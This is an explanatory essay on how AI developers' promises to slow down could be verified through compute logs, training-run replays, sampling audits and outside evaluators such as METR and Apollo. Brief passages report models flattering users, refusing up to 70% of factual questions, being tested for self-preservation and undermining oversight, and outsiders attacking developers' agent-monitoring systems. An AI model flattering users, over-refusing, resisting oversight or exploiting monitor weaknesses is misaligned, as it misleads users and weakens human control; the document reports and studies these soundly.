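Each log entry records who ran the workload, when, and on what type of chip. For research, the company also attaches the code and datasets, and notes which AI agent started the job and which further jobs or agents that job started. An auditor can then follow a chain of experiments even if no human launched most of them. When someone uses a finished model, the company records which model it was, how much text it processed and whether the results feed into training.

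The company uses AI and human reviewers to classify the workloads. It also has to convert different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and the result depends on the conversion ratio. If a company serves customers with 100,000 H100s and trains on 100,000 newer chips, training takes up 71% of its computing when each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, but 80% when each counts as four. Two honest companies could choose different ratios, since a new chip may be much faster at one job and only slightly faster at another, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios. They also want an estimate of idle computing, which includes spare machines and racks that haven't started work.

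In the paper's example, a company that isn't slowing down devotes 66% of its computing to capabilities and 19% to serving customers. After a slowdown, those shares are 20% and 51%. Along with its own figures, the company would publish its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from its non-capabilities research. A project's chance of being chosen would be proportional to the computing it used, so one that used 10% of the GPU-hours would be ten times as likely to be chosen as one that used 1%.

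Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish the report where a false statement would have serious consequences. They suggest including it first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then in financial disclosures as soon as possible. Executives might still lie, and employees might conspire without their knowledge, but a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a good reason to check them.

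A company could also evade the procedure by misdescribing some of its work or leaving it out of the log. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure by taking additional measures.

The 6% is an estimate of what auditors could achieve, not a result from a real audit. If it means 6 percentage points of a company's total computing, a reported 20% could really be 26%. That is still far below 66%, so B could be confident that A had slowed down a great deal, but not that A had kept a promise to stay below 20%. A and B could allow for the error by requiring each other to report no more than 14%.

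Anyone who sets a limit on computing has to decide what to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws that apply above a certain training cost or amount of computing. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, intended to make the rules harder to game without discouraging companies from reducing risks. For example, a company might run fewer safety tests if those tests counted towards the limit.

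*How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project published shortly after the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" statement, describes a way to avoid some of the classification. The government could require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research with few exceptions. A company that used the 25% for capabilities work would pay for it and then share the benefits with its competitors. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the percentages. However, researchers may avoid experiments on the company's best models, since publication would reveal how those models work. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% for this published research and raising it if the arrangement works.

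### Replaying parts of a training run

An auditor can test a log entry about a training run by repeating some of the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit for this idea.

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, the computer processes a batch of data and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change each parameter. Anyone with the parameters from before a step and the same data and settings can repeat the step and compare the results.

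The results won't match exactly, even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they go, and different chips add them up in different orders. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An auditor has to distinguish these small differences from signs of cheating.

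Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, developed a method for doing so. They designed it for customers who pay an outside provider to train an existing model further and want to know that the provider did the work as ordered:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and all the settings, including the order of the data.
2. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals and publishes a hash that covers all the saved states.
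3. A public random number then selects some of the intervals for checking.
4. Each member of a committee reruns the selected intervals from their saved starting points, and compares the gradients at the end with those from the provider's saved states.
5. If the differences are no larger than honest chips could produce, the provider gets paid. If any interval fails, it loses the payment and some or all of a deposit.

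The provider has to publish the hash before anyone draws the random number. Otherwise it could do the selected intervals properly and cheat on the rest.

Su and colleagues repeated training on ten types of chip to measure how much results can differ without cheating. When testing for cheating, they allowed three times those differences. They tried four kinds of shortcut on models for language, image recognition and image generation, altering 200 of the 1,000 intervals in each test. The method rejected every altered interval and no honest ones. They also tested a provider that knew the rules and tried to change the model's answers in chosen cases. With no checks, the provider succeeded in 86% of cases with the language model. When it had to stay within the permitted differences, it never succeeded. An older method, Proof-of-Learning, let the provider succeed every time on the same model when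 the saved states were 2,000 steps apart.

Su and colleagues estimated the computing and storage needed to check a training run of a million steps. If the provider saves a state every 2,000 steps, there are 500 intervals, and checking 5% of them means rerunning 25. With a committee of five, this would add 14.3% to the computing needed for training. Saving every 2,000 steps instead of at every step would reduce storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB.

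The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee checks. If a provider falsified one of 500 intervals, the committee would have a 5% chance of selecting it. If the provider falsified 50, the chance of selecting at least one would be about 93%.

The check could also wrongly reject honest providers. Su and colleagues observed false rejections of up to 1.1% of honest intervals when they set the permitted differences using one dataset and applied them to another. At that rate, if errors are independent, a check of 25 intervals would wrongly reject an honest provider about 24% of the time. The rate was much lower in most of their tests, and their cost calculations assume a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting a whole run.

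Checking a frontier developer would be much harder than these tests. The cost estimate is for training about 25 million of a model's four billion parameters on one type of graphics card. The method also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that the provider cares about money. It provides no privacy during the check, so A would have to show the committee its data and model. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning the work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, but call this "a tall order".

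If A overcame these difficulties, it could show B that a declared run was what A said it was. But B could not tell from a replay of the run whether A was also training another model.

### Computing that nobody declared

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat checks on declared and undeclared computing as separate tasks. Checking for undeclared computing raises the completeness problem, because a verifier has to account for everything that known data centres do and also establish that there are no hidden ones.

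In a known data centre, a verifier can compare the GPU-hours available with the GPU-hours accounted for. If A has 100,000 chips, they provide 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. Suppose A's verified workloads add up to 30.3 million, and another 2.3 million were idle. That leaves 1 million GPU-hours, or about 3%, unexplained. If the gap continues at that rate from 1 January to 1 March, it will total about 4.2 million. If the threshold T in A's promise is 5 million GPU-hours, the unexplained time is too little for a run above T, so B doesn't need to know what the chips were doing. B does need to find out if T is 2 million, because the unexplained time would be enough for a run above it.

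The calculation depends on an accurate count of A's chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies are involved in making the chips. If the owner lets them in, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Most of the other methods Scher and Thiergart examined would need years of research.

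Baker and colleagues describe six types of check, which they call layers. Each layer, if complete, could verify compliance on its own, and together the layers would cover one another's weaknesses. The table also includes physical inspections, which Scher and Thiergart discuss.

| Check | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement | Those who know about a violation may be few and loyal |
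| Interviews with staff | Fairly simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Already in use for other purposes | Other parties can't easily verify the findings |
| Physical inspections | Possible immediately | The owner has to admit inspectors |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Needs research | Nobody has shown how to match the data reliably to declared work |
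| Power meters and other sensors, combined with reruns | Needs research | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted computers |
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but not secure enough | Verifiers may not trust the manufacturer, and owners may have to replace chips |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the checks on hardware until researchers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly rate rules about computing in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had inspected. By contrast, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing among the things that can be verified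 today or in the near future.

The difference may come from the opponent each has in mind. Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that states can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. A and B are companies, and if they operate in the same country, a court or regulator may be able to demand their records. They also lack a state's power to silence employees, so checks that rely on staff could work better between companies than between governments, though a company has no intelligence service.

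Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes two firms that are already developing hardware and software checks. Lucid Computing is building software that runs in a protected part of a chip and reports whether the chip is running a particular model or training one. Amodo Design reruns parts of a data centre's work to confirm that the centre is using an approved model. Both checks need the hardware owner's cooperation, and neither can detect training in a hidden data centre.

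*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. Small devices on the network cables would hash all the data that passes between A's servers. B would receive only the hashes, and A would keep the data. Later, B would choose random periods, and A would have to load the data from those periods into a computer with no outside connection. That computer would check the data against the hashes and release only an answer in a form both sides had agreed on, such as whether A had used an approved model.

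The system exists only as a design. The goal is to install it within weeks or months, for less than 10% and ideally less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. *A System Overview* also questions whether total shares of computing, like those Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish, are detailed enough to reveal covert development. They are clearly too coarse to check a promise to use only approved models. For a promise to limit capabilities compute to 20%, the share is what B needs to know, but B needs some evidence about individual workloads before it can believe the total.

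### How many projects to check

An auditor can't investigate every workload in detail, so B has to know how much misreporting a sample would reveal. Let *f* be the share of projects that A has misreported, and *r* the probability that the auditor recognises a misreported project when it comes up. A single random pick exposes misreporting with probability *fr* and misses it with probability 1 − *fr*. If the picks are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* picks exposes it is

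P = 1 − (1 − *fr*)ᵏ

For the 30 projects that Dean and Larsen suggest, the results are:

| Share misreported (*f*) | Auditor recognises all misreported projects (*r* = 1) | Auditor recognises half (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 14% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 10% | 96% | 79% |
| 25% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Large projects are more likely to be selected for audit, so *f* here is the share of the category's computing that is misreported, not the share of its projects. This helps B, because misreporting that is too small to detect is usually too small to matter. If non-capabilities research takes up 20% of A's computing, misreporting 5% of it would add only 1 percentage point to A's capabilities compute. To raise its capabilities compute from 20% to 25% of its total, A would have to misreport a quarter of the category, and an auditor who recognised only half of the misreported projects would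 still have a 98% chance of finding one.

B could ask for a larger sample or a better-informed auditor. If A has misreported 5% of its projects, an auditor who recognises every misreported project must sample 59 projects for a 95% chance of finding one. An auditor who recognises half of them must sample 119. Letting the auditor read the code and question the engineers may take less work than doubling the sample.

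Repeated reports also help. An auditor with a 53% chance of catching A in one report has a 95% chance of catching it at least once in four reports, or about two months' worth. But this assumes that the auditor's chance of catching A in each report is independent of the others. If some projects are too technical for any outsider to classify correctly, the auditor will miss them in every report.

A shouldn't choose the sample itself. As in the method of Su and colleagues, it could first publish a hash of its complete project list and then use a public random number to select the 30 projects. The formula still applies only to projects on the list, because a project that A leaves off has no chance of being selected, however large the sample.

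### How much checking is enough

A 79% chance of detection may be more than B needs or far too little, depending on what A would gain by cheating. If A could cheat only once, B could work out the answer as it would for a deposit, from the gain and the chance of getting caught. But A and B face the decision again with every report, and the main thing A stands to lose may be the agreement itself. Game theorists call this a repeated game.

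Five quantities matter:

- *S* is what A loses in each period once cooperation has ended.
- *D*, the discount factor, is the value to A of a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. If *D* is 0.9, A values next period's payoff at 90% as much.
- *q* is the probability of an alarm after A cheats.
- *a* is the probability of a false alarm when A is honest.
- *G* is A's one-time gain from cheating.

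Assume that any alarm ends the agreement for good. If A stays honest, the agreement is worth *S* in this period, and it survives into the next with probability 1 − *a*. Its total value, *V*, is therefore

*V* = *S* + *D*(1 − *a*)*V*, which gives *V* = *S* / (1 − *D*(1 − *a*))

If A cheats once, it gains *G* but raises the probability of an alarm from *a* to *q*. This costs it *D*(*q* − *a*)*V* on average. Cheating doesn't pay if *G* is no larger than

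*D*(*q* − *a*)*S* / (1 − *D*(1 − *a*))

If *D* = 0.9, *S* = 1 and *q* = 0.785 (the unrounded chance of detection from the example with 30 projects), and there are no false alarms, A won't cheat for a gain of less than about 7.1. That is about seven times what A gets from one period of cooperation. If 5% of honest reports set off an alarm, the limit falls to about 4.6.

Most of this fall occurs because false alarms shorten the life of the agreement. With a 5% false alarm rate, an honest developer triggers an alarm once every 20 reports on average, or about every nine months if it reports every two weeks. The value of the agreement to A drops from 10 to 6.9, and A has less reason to protect an agreement that is likely to collapse anyway. A smaller part of the fall occurs because A may now trigger an alarm even if it is honest.

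An auditor who fails to recognise half of the misreported projects would reduce the limit from 7.1 to 4.8, and a 5% false-alarm rate reduces it slightly more. False alarms do even more harm if A cares more about the future. With *D* = 0.98, a 5% rate reduces the limit from about 38 to about 10.

A 5% rate is also hard to achieve when the auditor checks 30 projects and a single suspicious one sets off the alarm. The auditor could wrongly flag only about one honest project in 585. If it wrongly flagged 1%, 26% of honest reports would end in a false alarm. A and B could instead require more than one suspicious project. The table assumes that the auditor flags 1% of honest projects and every misreported one, and that a cheating developer misreports 5%:

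| Flagged projects needed for an alarm | False alarms when A is honest | Alarms when A cheats | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 84% | 1.6 |
| Two | 3.6% | 54% | 3.4 |
| Three | 0.3% | 26% | 2.3 |

If the auditor waits for two flagged projects before acting, instead of one, it misses many more violations but deters A from cheating even when A would gain more than twice as much. A threshold of three flagged projects is too high.

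A and B could also investigate an alarm before ending the agreement. If a follow-up clears 90% of false alarms and confirms 90% of real ones, the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the detection rate falls from 78.5% to about 71%. The limit then rises from 4.6 to 6.0. *A System Overview* recommends testing the equipment beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and agreeing on how much more A has to disclose at each stage of an investigation. The investigation has to end with a finding of either a technical error or deliberate cheating, because A has little reason to fear being caught if it can explain away every alarm as a malfunction.

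Su and colleagues found that the difference between *q* and *a* also determines the size of the deposit a provider must make. As long as detection is more likely than a false rejection, a large enough deposit makes cheating unprofitable, but the required deposit grows as the two probabilities get closer. In their example, a provider must deposit about $493 if the committee checks 5% of the intervals and about $2,436 if it checks 1%.

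Better detection alone can't deter every violation. With *D* = 0.9 and *S* = 1, even an auditor who caught all cheating and never raised a false alarm would deter only violations that gain A up to 9. If A expected a lasting lead over its rivals, it might gain much more. To deter such a violation, B would need A to risk something besides the agreement, such as a large deposit or legal liability for false figures.

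## Checks by outside evaluators and by competitors

If a developer leaves a training run out of its log, checking the entries will not reveal the omission. An outside evaluator working inside the company has a better chance of finding it, because the evaluator can ask an engineer what a group of chips was doing last week and then look for that work in the log.

An evaluator can also check whether a breach was deliberate. Suppose A was due to pause on 1 January, but a large run continued until the 14th and A blames a scheduling error. The log shows only that the run stopped late, but messages from early January may show whether a manager knew about the deadline and ignored it.

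Even an honest company's records omit problems that the company doesn't know about, but outside evaluators can find some of them. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that a developer uses to monitor its AI agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did it at OpenAI. Both times, the outsiders found vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about.

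### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI contributed to that pace. Its team saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

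METR's main measure was an Anthropic index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

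Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure very uncertain. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company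 by as much.

Nobody could have reached METR's estimate from public information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with an earlier model, and METR's was higher because it included newer internal models. Mowshowitz writes that with released models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

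METR measured the quantity that a promise to slow down would cover, although it was not checking such a promise. The interval is so wide that the method could confirm a large slowdown but not a small one. If Anthropic had slowed by 20%, the figure would have fallen from 1.9 to about 1.5, which is still inside the interval.

### The public report and the private evidence

Anthropic said in an August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR read both this report and a private version. It concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

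The two published figures are compatible. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's own past pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be about 1.18, and AI would make the work about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had not reached a factor of two. METR's figures are also for October, two months after the report. Readers therefore can't derive METR's criticism from these numbers and have to trust METR's reading of the private evidence.

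When a promise takes effect at a threshold, a developer that alone decides whether it has crossed the threshold also decides when the promise begins to bind. An outside evaluator can at least open that decision to challenge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company also seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

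An evaluator can also get a developer to change its public account. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

### Anthropic's redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted the report, identify which findings depended on the missing evidence, and freely state its main conclusions about risk. Even so, METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. METR's own view was also incomplete because Anthropic had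 refused a few requests for data.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were also commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

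The safety argument is plausible, since a detailed account of what sped up Anthropic's research would show competitors where to invest. But a company that cared only about its competitive position would have removed much the same material, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers can't tell how much each reason contributed to the decision to remove it.

Assessments don't always need such heavy redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But it covered a different subject, and information about what makes research faster is probably more valuable to a rival.

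Anthropic could let somebody else read the full text. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. OpenAI has agreed that one of its evaluators, Transluce, will give unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neither arrangement lets a competitor see the evidence, so developer B would still depend on someone else's judgement.

A hash can at least reveal later changes to the redacted text. METR could combine each paragraph with a different random number, hash each result and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. The public version would print each redacted paragraph's hash in its place. If Anthropic released a redacted paragraph and its random number in 2028, readers could check that METR had written exactly those words in 2026.

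### What Apollo can publish from conversations

Apollo Research plans two public reports on its pilot at OpenAI. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week in October. There are three possible results:

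| What happens next | What Apollo can publish | What the reader has as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI attests to the remark | The fact, with OpenAI's confirmation | A statement that OpenAI can't easily repudiate |
| Apollo finds a week missing from the monitor's records | The fact, with its own evidence | The records, subject to any redactions |
| OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no other proof | That OpenAI declined, and what Apollo therefore couldn't conclude | The refusal |

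An unsigned remark on its own can therefore only help Apollo decide where to look. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. An attested statement is also better evidence of the company's position than the remark, and it spares Apollo from identifying the engineer. But the rule is least useful when only a few people know about a problem and have left no written record of it.

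How much a reader learns from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose a reader thinks a remark has a 30% chance of describing a real problem, and that OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of remarks that describe real problems and 20% of all others. After a refusal, the reader's estimate should rise to 63% (0.24/0.38). If OpenAI refused every request, the estimate should stay at 30%. Apollo should therefore report how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined.

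Apollo can also guard against a later dispute over what the engineer said by writing down the remark immediately, asking the engineer to check the wording, and time-stamping a hash of the note. The engineer may prefer not to sign the note, because a signature would identify them if it leaked.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. According to Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, OpenAI understood the pilot to cover "one part of one model's training". If Apollo finds no problem, that will be evidence about little beyond the part it examined.

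Transluce accepted a different restriction for its six-week pilot with OpenAI. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under that rule, METR could not have published an estimate of Anthropic's progress that included unreleased models.

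### Interviews and staff who come forward

Interviews can reveal a missing log entry only if the evaluator meets someone who knows about it. Suppose 20 of A's 500 engineers know about an undeclared run. An evaluator who interviews 15 engineers chosen at random has about a 46% chance of meeting at least one who knows. If only half of those who know would mention it, the chance of hearing about the run falls to about 26%. If A chooses the interviewees, the chance may be zero. METR's interviews at Anthropic covered a wide range of topics that the two sides had agreed on in advance, but left out particularly sensitive ones.

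Outside evaluators don't have to rely on luck if an engineer volunteers information, but the engineer takes a personal risk. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients, so an engineer may have better protection when writing to the attorney general than when talking to an evaluator such as METR.

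OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers in 2026, for allegedly sharing information with METR, shows how serious the risk can be. Outsiders can hardly judge such an allegation, because the information is confidential. Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees dismissed, had dealt with outside evaluators as part of his job.

A developer won't let evaluators in unless it can punish real leaks. But if employees can't tell an authorised answer from a leak, most will say as little as possible, including those with nothing damaging to report. The developer and the evaluator should therefore agree in writing on what employees may discuss, protect anyone who answers in good faith, and let somebody outside the company's management decide disputed cases. Without such rules, an evaluator should treat employees' silence as very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

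### Money, access and secrecy

Financial auditors usually depend on fees from the companies they audit. METR instead relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free access to models. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, so it could probably withstand losing any one developer's goodwill. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

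Goodfire, another of OpenAI's evaluators, has a closer relationship with the company. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is still awkward for an evaluator to report impartially on a company that might buy it.

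Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the developer for access. METR criticised Anthropic's February report and was still able to examine the company more deeply in August, which suggests that it didn't lose access over the criticism. But readers can't see what an evaluator chose not to write, and a developer that expects a bad review may never invite one. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but OpenAI could also use the screening to exclude a known critic. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for further access OpenAI granted or declined.

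Evaluators that hold several developers' secrets are also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers therefore have good reason to limit what evaluators can take away, but much less reason to limit what evaluators can look at on the company's own machines.

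### When competitors test each other's models

A competitor has the expertise to test a model and a motive to find its faults. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models. They switched off some of the models' usual external safeguards and published their findings in parallel in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic's researchers placed OpenAI's models in simulated situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with misuse, report wrongdoing or try to preserve themselves. They also tested how well the models could undermine safety tests and oversight. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. The general-purpose models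 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. All the models from both companies except o3 flattered users to some degree.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models refused far fewer but gave more false answers.

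The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a developer may already have used its own tests to improve its own models. But each company published results unflattering to itself, which makes the findings more believable. Both companies also kept a small promise to test each other and publish the results.

These tests could not verify a promise about the pace of development. Each company tested the other's finished models, and the results would have been the same whether the other had stopped all training that summer or doubled it. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run (the long first stage of training) until at least January 2027. OpenAI could test every public Claude model without learning whether that run had begun. To find out, it would need access to Anthropic's computing records or staff, which Anthropic is much more likely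 to give to a neutral evaluator than to a competitor.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

Researchers can also check promises without any access to the companies. In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, starting in 2023. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed.

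OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average on that measure was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company was keeping that commitment, though it may have been. Companies have a good reason to say little about their defences, so the rubric probably underrates some of them on security. It can also overrate a company that publishes an excellent policy and ignores it. The scores are therefore better evidence of how openly companies report on their commitments than of whether they keep them.

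These scores are still useful because anyone can reproduce them using the same rubric and documents. They also show where an inspection inside the company would add the most information. For example, an evaluator could inspect a company's defences against theft and publish a finding that they meet a named standard, without revealing how they work.

### Tests that outsiders can repeat

When an evaluator tests a public model, others can check the result by rerunning the test, but they need the exact model version, questions, settings and scoring program. Some of the tools already exist. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is a free program for running such tests, and Anthropic released Petri, in which one AI model puts another through simulated situations and a third scores the conversations.

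The evaluator should publish a hash of the test before running it, so that nobody can drop inconvenient questions afterwards. It should also keep some questions secret until it has the results, since the developer could otherwise train the model to pass.

A model's answers vary, so two honest teams will get slightly different results. Suppose each team runs 500 new scenarios from the same program, and the model misbehaves in 6% of the first team's and 9% of the second's. If the model hasn't changed, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the second team shouldn't accuse anyone yet. With 2,000 scenarios each, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000.

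Outsiders can't repeat a test on a model that only its developer can use, but a second evaluator, preferably not chosen by the first, could repeat it inside the company. The developer should keep the tested version, record its hash and give both evaluators the same access. If the evaluators then disagree, they can compare the model's individual answers, and the developer can't attribute the difference to a later update.
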